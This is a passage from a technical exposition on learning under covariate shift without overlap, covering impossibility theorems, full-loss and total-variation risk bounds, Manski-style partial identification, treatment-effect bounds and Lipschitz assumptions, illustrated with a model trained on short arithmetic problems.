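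| Small distance and covariate shift | No | Interleaved points can have opposite labels |
| Good joint predictor and covariate shift | No | Several joint predictors can fit the source and disagree on the target |

The positive result comes from earlier work. The two negative results are theorems about every learner, including those that use unlabelled target data. Once the source and target inputs are fixed, for any learner and any sample sizes there is a labelling rule under which the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Random guessing does about as well on yes-or-no labels.

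The proofs use the two-rule argument. In the case with covariate shift and a small distance, the 200 points stay where they are and the source labels are all 0, but the target labels may be all 0 or all 1. A model trained on the source is perfect if the target labels are all 0 and fails almost completely if they are all 1, but the learner observes the same data either way.

The last row of the table is the closest to the running example. We assumed a single labelling rule in the first section, and a sufficiently large neural network can probably represent a procedure that solves problems of every length, so a good joint predictor exists. But the distance is large. It is at least 1 if two predictors in the class can disagree on exactly the problems of 6 to 10 steps, because those problems have probability 0 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The network can also represent rule B, and we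 cannot tell from the existence of a good joint predictor whether that predictor is the correct procedure or rule B.

### When reweighting makes learning worse

Ben-David and colleagues prove the last row with a construction that also shows how reweighting can backfire. The class again contains the threshold functions. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their label is 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9.

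Without weights, the best cutoff is 0.7. It is wrong only above 0.9, on 10% of the source, whereas answering 1 everywhere is wrong on 20%. Reweighting gives nearly all the weight to source points above 0.9, because the target inputs are there, so the learner answers 1 everywhere.

| Target labels | Target error without weights | Target error with weights |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0% | 100% |

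In the paper's first version of the example, source and target share the same inputs above 0.9, so the second row breaks covariate shift. The proof fixes this by interleaving source and target points above 0.9, as in the 200-point example. The density ratio is then undefined at the target points, but the reweighting method of Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) does not need it. The method chooses weights that make the source sample close to the target sample in the distance defined above.

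A good joint predictor exists in both cases. If the target labels are all 1, predicting 1 everywhere has no target error and 20% source error. If they are all 0, the cutoff at 0.7 has no target error and 10% source error. Narrowing the regions above 0.7 brings these source errors arbitrarily close to zero. The learner cannot tell from its data whether reweighting will help or hurt.

### Learning can be hard even with overlap

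Giving every target point a tiny source probability would restore overlap in these examples, but according to Ben-David and colleagues, it would not change what the examples show. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved that the required sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when overlap is very good.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates their result for a finite set of N possible inputs. The density ratio is never above 2. The class has just two predictors, "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them is perfect on the target. The distance between source and target, relative to this class, is zero. Yet no learner can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if its labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples together number fewer than

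√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N).

With a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 775,000 examples, to choose between two predictors.

Suppose N inputs are split at random into two halves, with one half labelled 0 and the other 1. The source is uniform over all inputs, and the target is uniform over one of the halves. Every target input then has the same label, but the learner does not know which. The unlabelled target inputs do not reveal it until one of them also appears in the labelled source sample. As in the birthday problem, such a match becomes likely once the samples contain roughly √N inputs.

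A learner that knew the true weights would need almost no data. The weights are 2 on the target half and 0 on the other, so a single source example with weight 2 is enough to determine the answer. *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (2019) therefore describes the result as one about unknown densities. The bound by Cortes and colleagues in the previous section takes the weights as known, so it does not count the data needed to learn them. Urner (2013) concludes in the doctoral thesis *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* that reweighting methods in general need unrealistically large training samples.

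The problem remains even when the labelling rule is smooth. For inputs in a d-dimensional cube and labels that change at a rate of at most λ, the survey gives the same bound with (λ + 1)^d in place of N. With λ = 3, d = 40 and the same ε and δ, the bound requires about 850 billion examples.

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that some hard cases do not make learning under covariate shift infeasible in general. It proves that if a problem is efficiently learnable without a shift, a shift with a bounded density ratio increases the required sample size only polynomially. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) explains that the two results are compatible because they assume different prior knowledge. If the learner knows a class of limited complexity that contains a perfect predictor for the source, ordinary training can make the source error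 as small as desired, and the target error is at most the source error times the largest weight. With weights up to 2, a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 2%. In the hard case, the class fits only the target, and both of its predictors are wrong on half of the source.

Ben-David and Urner also show that in some settings nearly all of the large sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect, while the number of labels needed is no larger than in ordinary learning. One of their algorithms divides the input space into small boxes, discards the source examples in boxes without any target inputs, and trains on the rest. The unlabelled inputs help by showing which labelled examples are relevant, but in the running example there are no labelled eight-step problems to select.

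### An unchanged rule that nobody can check

Covariate shift requires pₛ(y | x) = pₜ(y | x). For an eight-step problem, pₛ(y | x) is the probability that the source produces the problem with answer y, divided by the probability that it produces the problem with any answer. Both probabilities are zero, so pₛ(y | x) is undefined.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, formalize this observation as a lemma. A distribution does not determine its conditional probabilities on sets of inputs that have probability zero. If the target's support extends beyond the source's, the average of a source conditional probability over the target is therefore arbitrary. The usual measure of how much the labelling rule has changed is such an average. In the running example, it could be the share of target problems on which the source and target rules disagree. The covered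 half contributes nothing to this share, but the uncovered half can contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how one fills in the source rule there.

Source and target data cannot confirm or refute the claim that the labelling rule did not change for hard problems. Labelling some eight-step problems would reveal the target rule for them, but there is no source rule to compare it with. The first section gave the claim a meaning by assuming a single rule for all problems, whether or not the source can produce them. This assumption does not narrow down the answers, since rules A and B both satisfy it.

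An earlier error bound, from 2019, contains the undefined quantity. Chen and Xia note that computing this bound requires the true labelling rules outside the supports. They could therefore compare it with their bound only on artificial tasks for which they had written the rules. Their bound avoids the undefined quantity by comparing the labels of target inputs with those of nearby source inputs.

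### Averaging over plausible rules

All of these impossibility results concern the worst case. A critic can object that a learner should not have to prepare for arithmetic to change after the fifth step, since nobody expects it to. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, formalize this objection with a prior, a probability distribution over combinations of source distribution, target distribution and labelling rule. They judge a learner by its average target risk over the prior.

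The best learner discards every rule that contradicts the labels and updates the probabilities of the others. For each input, it gives the answer with the highest total probability. With ρ(y | x) for that probability, the lowest achievable risk is

1 − Eₜ[max over y of ρ(y | x)].

Suppose the prior gives rule A a probability of 90% and rule B 10%. Both rules predict every easy problem's label correctly, so no number of easy labels changes these probabilities. The best learner therefore uses rule A. It makes no errors on easy problems and, on average over the prior, errs on 10% of hard ones, so its average target risk is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. That risk would be 0.5% if the prior probability of A were 99%, and 25% if it were 50%.

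An average-case analysis can therefore give useful numbers where the density ratio is undefined. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the inputs lie on a circle, and the prior contains only rules that divide the circle with a straight line through its centre. The source is a quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, the best average risk is 0, because opposite points always have opposite labels. If the target is a neighbouring quarter, the best average risk is 0.125. Neither target overlaps the source, and the opposite quarter is easier even though it is farther away.

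Another of their examples shows the effect of partial coverage. The labels switch at a cutoff somewhere between −1 and 1, with every position equally likely, and the target inputs are spread over the same interval. If the source covers only inputs below −1 and above 1, the lowest achievable average risk is 0.25. Extending the source inwards to −0.5 and 0.5 lowers this to about 0.06, because the uncovered gap is half as wide and contains the cutoff only half the time.

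Unlabelled target data can also help under a suitable prior. For example, suppose the source labels show which side of the boundary has which label, and under the prior the boundary always runs through the middle of the target inputs. A large unlabelled sample shows where the middle is, so the best average risk is 0 even without any overlap. This does not contradict the two-rule argument, because there A and B come with the same target inputs, while here the prior links different rules to different inputs.

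All of these numbers depend on a prior that easy problems can only partly test. Labels for problems of 1 to 5 steps can eliminate a rule that gets those problems wrong, but they cannot change the relative odds of rules that give the same answers to those problems. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify the prior precisely, but expect that they can in some cases, for instance when related graphical models, which describe how variables depend on one another, generate the source and target inputs. Theorems on length generalization make a stricter assumption, excluding all rules outside a specified family.

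A low average risk also does not rule out a high actual risk if an unlikely rule is true. The 5% in the example combines a 90% chance of no errors with a 10% chance of getting every hard problem wrong. If B is the true rule, the target risk is 50%, and collecting more easy problems will not reveal this.

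## Bounds that charge full loss to uncovered problems

No data can determine u, the error rate on uncovered problems, but u must lie between 0 and 1. This alone confines the target risk to an interval as wide as the uncovered mass. The interval is informative when few of the users' problems are uncovered but nearly useless when half are.

### The full-loss interval

Let A be the part of the target risk that comes from covered problems, q the uncovered mass, and M the largest possible loss. As in the section on importance weighting, the target risk splits into two parts:

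Rₜ(h) = A + Σ pₜ(x) ℓ(x), summed over the uncovered inputs.

Each loss in the sum is between 0 and M, and the probabilities add up to q, so

A ≤ Rₜ(h) ≤ A + Mq.

Importance weighting estimates A because overlap holds on the covered problems. Unlabelled target problems are enough to estimate q. In the running example A = 0.02, q = 0.5 and M = 1, so the target risk is between 0.02 and 0.52. If only 5% of the users' problems had more than five steps, A would be 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038, and the interval would be 0.038 to 0.088.

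By counting the hard problems in a sample of 1,000 user questions, a developer can estimate q, the share of questions that are hard, to within about 0.03. The upper end of the interval is then uncertain by about the same amount. A larger sample reduces this uncertainty, but the interval is still 0.5 wide.

No bound can be tighter without further assumptions. Suppose a fixed trained model answers every hard problem correctly. Then u = 0, and the target risk is at the lower end. If the correct answer is always the model's answer plus 1, then u = 1, and the risk is at the upper end. The training data are equally likely in both cases, as with rules A and B in the previous section. Varying the share of hard problems that the model answers correctly gives every value in between.

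With other losses, the upper end can be lower than A + Mq. Suppose the loss is squared error and all correct answers lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible loss is 1, but a prediction of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so its loss is at most 0.25. A model that predicts 0.5 on every uncovered problem has a target risk of at most A + 0.25q. With cross-entropy, the upper end is infinite, because the loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives the correct answer approaches zero.

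Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, derived a bound that contains the same charge as a separate term. It concerns ensembles of classifiers that vote, and it limits the error rate of a randomly chosen voter. The bound adds up three terms:

- half the rate at which two randomly chosen voters disagree on target inputs
- a weighted measure of how often both voters are wrong on the source
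- the worst error rate of any voter outside the source support, multiplied by the target probability there

Germain and colleagues point out that nobody can evaluate the worst error rate without extra assumptions, but that the last term never exceeds the uncovered mass. The first term measures disagreement between models, so it is zero for the single model in the running example. With the largest density ratio as the weight, the bound is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.52, which is the upper end of the full-loss interval.

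### Total-variation bounds

Many bounds for domain adaptation add a distance between the source and target input distributions to the source risk. *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation* (2020) restates a well-known version that adds the sum of |pₜ(x) − pₛ(x)| over all inputs, plus the combined source and target error of the best predictor in the class. In the running example, the sum of differences is 1, so the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't rule out any error rate.

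Under covariate shift, a sharper version is easy to derive. The loss at each input is the same function in source and target, so

Rₜ(h) − Rₛ(h) = Σ (pₜ(x) − pₛ(x)) ℓ(x) ≤ M Σ max(pₜ(x) − pₛ(x), 0).

The last sum is the total variation distance. It counts all the probability that the target has in excess of the source, even on problems that the source covers well. The table compares the resulting upper bound with the full-loss interval for three targets. In each case, the training problems are equally likely to have 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 steps.

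| Target | Total variation | Uncovered mass | Total-variation upper bound | Full-loss upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 steps, equally common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 5% of problems above 5 steps | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.088 |
| 1 to 5 steps, half of them with 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.0475 |

The last row is the worked example from the section on importance weighting. The source covers every problem in that example, so the full-loss interval shrinks to the exact target risk of 4.75%. The total-variation bound is 34% because five-step problems are more common in use than in training.

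A multiple of the source can reduce this waste. Dhouib and Maghsudi (2022), in *Connecting sufficient conditions for domain adaptation*, define a one-sided discrepancy between measures whose total masses may differ. It is zero whenever the first measure nowhere exceeds the second. Comparing the target with β times the source in this way gives, for any β ≥ 0,

Rₜ(h) ≤ β Rₛ(h) + M Σ max(pₜ(x) − β pₛ(x), 0).

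With β = 1 this is the total-variation bound. For the target in the last row, β = 2.5 makes the second term zero, and the bound becomes 2.5 × 4% = 10%. As β grows, the second term falls towards M times the uncovered mass but never below it, because eight-step problems have zero probability under the training distribution and multiplying that by β still gives zero.

The total-variation bound does have one advantage. It contains no density ratios, so rare training examples with huge weights can't make its estimate unstable.

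### A threshold for poor coverage

Johansson and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use importance weights where the source density is at least some threshold ε and a worst-case charge where it is lower. The truncated weights are

w_ε(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x) if pₛ(x) ≥ ε, and w_ε(x) = 1 if pₛ(x) < ε.

The bound, which is Lemma 1 of their paper, follows in four steps.

1. Where pₛ(x) ≥ ε, the contribution pₜ(x) ℓ(x) to the target risk equals pₛ(x) w_ε(x) ℓ(x), as in ordinary importance weighting.
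2. Where pₛ(x) < ε, split the contribution into pₛ(x) ℓ(x) and (pₜ(x) − pₛ(x)) ℓ(x). The first piece is the source loss with weight 1.
3. Adding everything up, the target risk is Eₛ[w_ε(x) ℓ(x)] plus the sum of (pₜ(x) − pₛ(x)) ℓ(x) over the inputs with pₛ(x) < ε.
4. In that sum, drop the terms in which the source exceeds the target, since they are not positive, and replace the loss by M in the others.

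The result is

Rₜ(h) ≤ Eₛ[w_ε(x) ℓ(x)] + M d_ε,

where d_ε is the sum of pₜ(x) − pₛ(x) over the inputs with pₛ(x) < ε and pₜ(x) ≥ pₛ(x). Johansson and colleagues call d_ε the support sufficiency divergence. It lies between 0 and 1 and is not symmetric. Their lemma and their main theorem give its two arguments in opposite orders, but the derivation works only if the charge falls on target probability that the source lacks. For predictions from a learned representation, the theorem adds a term for the information that the representation discards.

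In the running example, let x be the number of steps and set ε = 0.01. Each easy step count has source probability 0.2 and keeps its weight of 0.5. Hard problems have source probability zero, so d_ε = 0.5 and the bound is 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52. If ε is above 0.2, every problem counts as poorly covered, so all the weights are 1 and the lemma reduces to the total-variation bound of 0.54.

Johansson and colleagues use two pairs of distributions to illustrate why support matters more than distance. In one pair, the source covers the whole target. In the other, the source misses part of the target, yet the maximum mean discrepancy, a common distance between distributions, is smaller. With ε = 0.2, Johansson and colleagues' own divergence is 0 for the pair with full coverage and 0.33 for the pair with the gap.

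If the violation of overlap is structural, any small ε gives the same answer. The choice of ε matters when the violation is practical. Suppose 5% of the users' problems have 6 to 10 steps, but only one in a thousand in the labelling pool does. The model's error rates are 4% on easy problems and 20% on hard ones, so its target risk is 0.048. A low threshold keeps the hard problems' true weight of 50. A higher threshold gives them weight 1 and charges 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.049 for them. The table shows the upper limits at 95% confidence from Cortes, Mansour and Mohri's formula in the section on importance weighting, assuming the weighted sample error equals its true value.

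| Labelled examples | Hard problems keep weight 50 | Hard problems charged in full |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.103 | 0.111 |
| 100,000 | 0.063 | 0.095 |

With 1,000 examples, the sample contains about one hard problem. Whether the model solves it changes the weighted estimate by 50 / 1,000 = 0.05, about as much as assigning full loss to all hard problems would add. Treating hard problems as uncovered therefore gives a lower limit than weighting them does. With 100,000 examples, the sample contains about a hundred hard problems, and ignoring the model's results on them wastes useful data.

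The threshold also depends on how the inputs are described. In the running example, each step count has a sizeable probability, but any particular wording of a word problem is extremely unlikely. If x were the full text, every problem would count as poorly covered at any practical ε. The lemma requires a description coarse enough for the source density to be meaningful, but detailed enough to distinguish the problems that training can produce from those it cannot.

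### Manski's worst-case bounds

The same interval has been used for longer in statistics and economics, where the unknown part is usually missing data. Suppose 20% of the people in a survey do not reply, and 60% of those who reply answer yes. The share of all the people surveyed who would answer yes is at least 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, if none of the non-respondents would, and at most 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68, if all of them would.

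In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) traces the idea to the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey, who in 1954 suggested worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers. Cochran later played the suggestion down because the resulting values were too large to be useful. Manski began the formal analysis in 1989. For any bounded outcome, the width of the bound on the average equals the share of missing outcomes times the outcome's range.

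Economists call a quantity *partially identified* if the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) contrasts this with the traditional view that a quantity is either known exactly or not known in any useful sense. In the running example, the data don't restrict u at all, but they partially identify the target risk, which must lie between 0.02 and 0.52.

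The usual way to get a single number is to assume that data are missing at random, so that the missing outcomes have the same distribution as the observed ones. In the running example, this makes both u and the target risk 4%. Normalised importance weights give the same figure, so a developer who uses them is in effect assuming that the model does as well on hard problems as on easy ones. Manski argues that such assumptions are rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments. His "law of decreasing credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

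Similar bounds apply to treatment effects. Nobody observes how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment, so half of the relevant outcomes are always missing. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) gives the calculation for each patient. If the patient received the treatment, the calculation uses the observed outcome. Otherwise, it uses the lowest possible outcome for the lower bound and the highest for the upper bound.

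Suppose half of the patients receive a drug, and 60% of them survive, compared with 40% of the others. Between 30% and 80% of all patients would survive if everyone received the drug, and between 20% and 70% if nobody did. The average effect of the drug on survival is then between 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 and 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the length of this interval always equals the full range of the outcome, here 1. The interval also always contains zero, so these bounds alone cannot show that a drug helps or harms.

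These bounds are wide because they don't assume any connection between one group of patients and another. The full-loss interval in the running example is narrower because the covariate-shift assumption lets us apply the error rate on easy training problems to easy user problems. Without this assumption, we could infer nothing from the labels about any target problem, and the interval would be 0 to 1.

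*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses worst-case bounds where overlap fails. It uses data from an old policy for assigning papers to reviewers to estimate how well a new one would work. Where the data cannot supply an outcome, such as a reviewer's confidence, the paper fills in the lowest possible score and then the highest. It widens both ends of the resulting interval to allow for sampling error.

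### Treatment effects without overlap

Susmann and colleagues apply the worst-case bound only to patients without overlap. For everyone else, they make the usual assumption that the data include every factor that influences both treatment and outcome. This assumption plays the same role as covariate shift because it lets the analyst use the outcomes of treated patients to predict how similar untreated patients would have responded.

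Let π be the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average outcomes of such patients with and without it. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The analyst picks a threshold c of at most 0.5 and treats patients with π ≤ c as if nobody like them ever received the treatment. Likewise, patients with π ≥ 1 − c count as if everyone like them received it. The part of the effect that the data identify is

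ψ(c) = E[μ₁ · 1(π > c) − μ₀ · 1(π < 1 − c)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Proposition 1 of the paper states that the average treatment effect lies between

ψ(c) − P(π ≥ 1 − c) and ψ(c) + P(π ≤ c).

The proof splits the average outcome under treatment into contributions from patients with π > c and patients with π ≤ c, and sets the unknown average for the second group to 0 or 1. It does the same for the average outcome without treatment. The interval's width is P(π ≤ c) + P(π ≥ 1 − c), the share of patients without adequate overlap.

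As an example, suppose 4% of patients almost never get a drug and 6% almost always do. Half of the patients in each of these groups survive under their usual care. Among the other 90%, the survival rate is 70% with the drug and 50% without. Then

ψ(c) = (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.06 × 0.5) − (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5) = 0.19,

and the average effect is between 0.19 − 0.06 = 0.13 and 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23. Unlike the original worst-case bounds, this interval excludes zero. In general it does so if the identified part of the effect is larger than the charge on the relevant side.

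The threshold c involves the same trade-off as ε in Lemma 1. If c is small, fewer patients count as lacking overlap, but the estimate of ψ(c) relies on patients with very unusual treatments. A treated patient with π = 0.005 has a weight of 200 in the standard estimate and can dominate it. Moving such patients to the uncovered group removes the large weights but adds the patients' share of the population to the width. If they make up 1% of the population, moving them adds 0.01 to the width, while keeping them might widen the confidence interval by far more.

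Susmann and colleagues compute intervals for a whole grid of thresholds and report the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. Picking the best limits after seeing the data would normally make the interval too narrow, so they widen all the intervals beforehand. In their experience with 162 settings, this raised the usual multiplier for 95% intervals from 1.96 to about 2.1. They also replace the sharp cutoff at c with a smooth one, chosen so that the smoothed bounds always contain the original ones.

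Under strong overlap, the method provably need not lose precision in large samples, as long as all the thresholds are low enough. With very weak overlap, standard estimates of the average effect do not reach the usual n^(−1/2) accuracy, but estimates of the smoothed bounds still do. Between these extremes, the conventional interval eventually becomes narrower than the interval for the bounds as the sample grows, but at any given sample size the interval for the bounds is narrower if overlap is close enough to very weak.

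Their main simulation has a true effect of 0.227 and includes a small group of patients whose treatment is almost certain. It compares the bounds with the conventional confidence interval around a doubly robust estimate. In datasets of 100 patients selected to contain at least one weight above 100, the average width was 0.46 for the bounds and 1.90 for the conventional interval, out of a maximum of 2. The bounds excluded zero in 49% of these datasets and the conventional interval in 3%. In datasets of 1,000 patients selected the same way, the average widths were 0.17 and 1.35.

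This selection favours the bounds. Without it, in samples of 100, the conventional interval excluded zero in 51% of datasets, compared with 34% for the bounds. With 1,000 patients, the median widths were similar, at 0.19 for the conventional interval and 0.20 for the bounds. But the conventional interval's average width was 0.90, compared with 0.19 for the bounds, because it covered the entire range in some datasets. Both methods also used correctly specified statistical models here, which analysts of real data can't count on.

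The main application concerns right heart catheterization, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart to monitor critically ill patients. The data record 72 characteristics for each of 5,735 patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure within 24 hours of admission. The narrowest interval for the effect on 30-day survival was −0.10 to −0.03, so the procedure appears to lower survival by 3 to 10 percentage points. The conventional interval ran from −1 to 1. Only a few patients have propensities near 0 or 1, so the charge is small. The result still depends on the assumption that the 72 characteristics include everything that influenced both treatment and survival.

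The paper compares the two methods on six datasets, with outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Treatment studied | People | Width of non-overlap interval | Width of conventional interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job training | 445 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Quitting smoking | 1,566 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Small school classes | 3,781 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| Legislator's race | 5,593 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Right heart catheterization | 5,735 | 0.08 | 2.00 |
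| Defendant's sex | 16,973 | 0.06 | 2.00 |

The bounds did worse only in the study of legislators, where the group without overlap was relatively large. That group is a far larger share of the running example, where half of the target lies outside the support, so no choice of threshold can make the interval narrower than 0.5.

### When the interval supports a decision

Suppose a developer will release the model only if its target risk is at most 10%. The full-loss interval is enough to make this decision if it lies entirely on one side of that limit. If 5% of the target distribution is uncovered, the risk is at most 8.8%, so the model passes whatever the correct answers to the hard problems are. If half is uncovered, the interval runs from 2% to 52%, and the model could pass or fail.

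For a model with a 4% error rate on covered problems, the upper end stays within a 10% limit only if the uncovered mass is at most (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.96 = 6.25%. If the limit is 5%, the uncovered mass can be at most about 1%. The lower end can also show that a model fails. If the limit were 1%, this model would exceed it at either of those uncovered masses, even if it solved every uncovered problem.

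The interval for the difference in error between two models can be much narrower than the interval for either model's error. If the models give the same answer to a hard problem, they are both right or both wrong, so the problem does not affect the difference. The charge is therefore only the target probability of uncovered problems on which the models disagree, and developers can measure that probability without labels.

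Suppose two models in the running example have error rates of 4% and 8% on easy problems. Their separate intervals for target risk are 0.02 to 0.52 and 0.04 to 0.54, which overlap almost completely. If they disagree on 2% of hard problems, the second model's target risk is between 0.01 and 0.03 higher than the first's (0.02 ± 0.5 × 0.02), so the first model is better under every possible labelling rule. If they disagree on 10% of hard problems, the difference is between −0.03 and 0.07, and either model could be better.

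If no option is better under every rule, the choice depends on the decision criterion. Manski discusses two criteria that do not require assigning probabilities to the unknown rules. Suppose the alternative to the model in the running example is a service with a known error rate of 30%.

- The maximin criterion picks the option with the best worst case. The model's worst error rate is 52%, so it picks the service.
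- The minimax-regret criterion compares each option with the best choice in hindsight. Choosing the model could cost up to 0.52 − 0.30 = 0.22, and choosing the service up to 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, so it picks the model.

If the developer can also divide the problems at random, the minimax-regret choice is to send 44% to the service and 56% to the model, which keeps regret to at most about 0.12. Manski stresses that none of these choices can be called optimal, only reasonable. To identify an optimal choice, the developer would have to assume one labelling rule and reject the rest without evidence.

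When source and target have no inputs in common, the interval is 0 to M for every predictor, even one that does well on the target. Johansson and colleagues discuss a benchmark whose source is plain images of handwritten digits and whose target is digits over colour photographs. The source gives the colour images probability zero, so the full-loss interval allows any error rate from 0 to 100%. In earlier experiments, classifiers trained only on the plain images were still more than 55% accurate on the colour ones, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits. Methods that also used unlabelled colour images exceeded 80%.

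One can also start from the decision and work out what assumption it needs. Susmann and colleagues describe a sensitivity analysis that replaces the 0-to-1 range for the unknown averages with narrower ranges and checks which of them would change the conclusion. In the running example, the target risk is 0.02 + 0.5u, so it is at most 10% exactly when u is at most 16%. A developer who promises to meet that 10% limit therefore has to defend the claim that the model gets no more than 16% of the hard problems wrong.

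## Assumptions that replace the full-loss charge

The full-loss interval allows for a model that gets every uncovered problem wrong. Putting an upper bound below 1 on u, the error rate on those problems, requires an assumption that connects hard problems with easy ones. Some assumptions of this kind reduce the full-loss charge, and one type removes it. Labelled easy problems can sometimes refute them, but cannot confirm that they hold for hard problems.

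### Error rates that change gradually

Suppose the model in the running example gets 4% of problems wrong at each length from one to five steps, and its error rate rises by at most 10 percentage points with each further step. The error rate is then at most 14% at six steps, 24% at seven, and so on up to 54% at ten. These limits average 34%, so the target risk is at most 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.19, compared with 0.52 in the full-loss interval.

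This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change:

|ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)| ≤ L · dist(x, x′),

where ℓ(x) is the error rate at x and dist is a measure of distance between inputs. Here the distance is the difference in the number of steps, and L is 0.10. The table shows how the upper bound depends on L.

| Largest rise per step | Upper limit on u | Upper limit on target risk |
|---|---|---|
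| 1 point | 7% | 0.055 |
| 4 points | 16% | 0.10 |
| 10 points | 34% | 0.19 |
| 20 points | 63% | 0.34 |
| 50 points | 91% | 0.47 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.52 |

Assuming instead that the error rate never falls as problems get longer would raise the lower end of the interval from 0.02 to 0.04 but leave the upper end unchanged.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use the Lipschitz condition to estimate how well a new policy would work from data collected under an old one. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions, such as which news article to show a visitor. Overlap fails if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. For an uncovered input x, the average outcome μ(x) must lie between

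- the largest value of μ(x′) − L · dist(x, x′) over all covered inputs x′, and
- the smallest value of μ(x′) + L · dist(x, x′) over the same inputs.

Khan and colleagues set this up as a pair of linear programs that find the lowest and highest total outcome satisfying the Lipschitz condition for every pair of data points. Solving such a program directly can take on the order of n⁵ operations for n data points. They show that the constraints between two uncovered points are redundant, because a bound that goes through another uncovered point is never tighter than the direct one. This gives an explicit formula that takes only about n² operations. As the sample grows, the resulting interval approaches the narrowest one that the assumption allows.

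The drawback is slow convergence. With k input variables, halving the typical error of the estimated bounds can require about 2^(k+2) times as much data (128 times for five variables), compared with four times for the full-loss bounds.

Khan and colleagues' first example uses 1,299 yeast proteins, each with eight measurements between 0 and 1 and one of four classes. An action is a guess at the class, and the old policy never guesses a class that a fitted model gives a probability below 5%. They drew samples of various sizes and checked whether the curve fitted to the covered data was consistent with the assumed L, and whether the interval contained the new policy's true value to within 0.01.

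| Assumed L | Fitted curve respects L, n = 1,000 | Fitted curve respects L, n = 10,000 | Interval contains true value, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

Covered data can therefore show that L is too small, although a sample of 1,000 did not show this for L = 2. In a second test on the same data, with simplified inputs and L = 1, an earlier method gave intervals 43% to 58% wider than the newer method's.

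The other example uses visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, where the outcome is whether a visitor clicked on the featured article. Khan and colleagues simulated an old policy that showed certain visitors only the more promising articles, and evaluated four less restrictive new policies. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap. With L = 1, the intervals were 91.5% narrower than the full-loss interval for the policy with the smallest gap and 73.5% narrower for the one with the largest. Trusting the fitted model outside the covered region overestimated the click rate.

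*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to continuous treatments. A modified treatment policy changes each person's actual treatment by a common rule, such as cutting everyone's pesticide exposure by 20%. Some of the resulting combinations of exposures may be rare or absent in the data. Koo and colleagues split the average outcome under the policy into a part inside a well-covered region, which they estimate, and a part outside it, which they bound. They match each outside point to an anchor, a comparison point inside the region, and assume that the average outcomes at the two points differ by at most L times the distance between them.

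If each point uses only one anchor, the nearest one gives the narrowest interval. Combining several anchors can narrow it further, but not when problems vary along a single dimension, such as the number of steps. In that case, five-step problems are the best anchor for every hard problem.

The nearest anchors all lie on the edge of the region. For continuous variables, the edge contains almost no data, and the usual methods for confidence intervals fail. Koo and colleagues therefore move the anchors slightly inwards, which makes the bounds a little wider but their estimates more stable. In simulations, their intervals contained the true value at least as often as intended, in settings where intervals from a standard method that assumes overlap did so too rarely. They also reanalysed a study of pesticide mixtures and high blood pressure in mothers. Methods that assume overlap had suggested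 that the policy was associated with a lower risk, but this conclusion no longer held once outcomes were allowed to vary even modestly outside the well-covered region.

### Why difficulty may not be smooth

A Lipschitz bound depends on the chosen distance. If the distance between two word problems is the number of characters in which they differ, changing an 8 to a 9 is a step of size 1, but it can change the correct answer and make a correct prediction wrong. L must then be 1 per character, and the loss on one problem puts no limit on the loss on any other. Khan and colleagues warn about distances like this, which count mismatches between categories. They add that the bounds are also loose in spaces with very many dimensions, because most points there are far apart.

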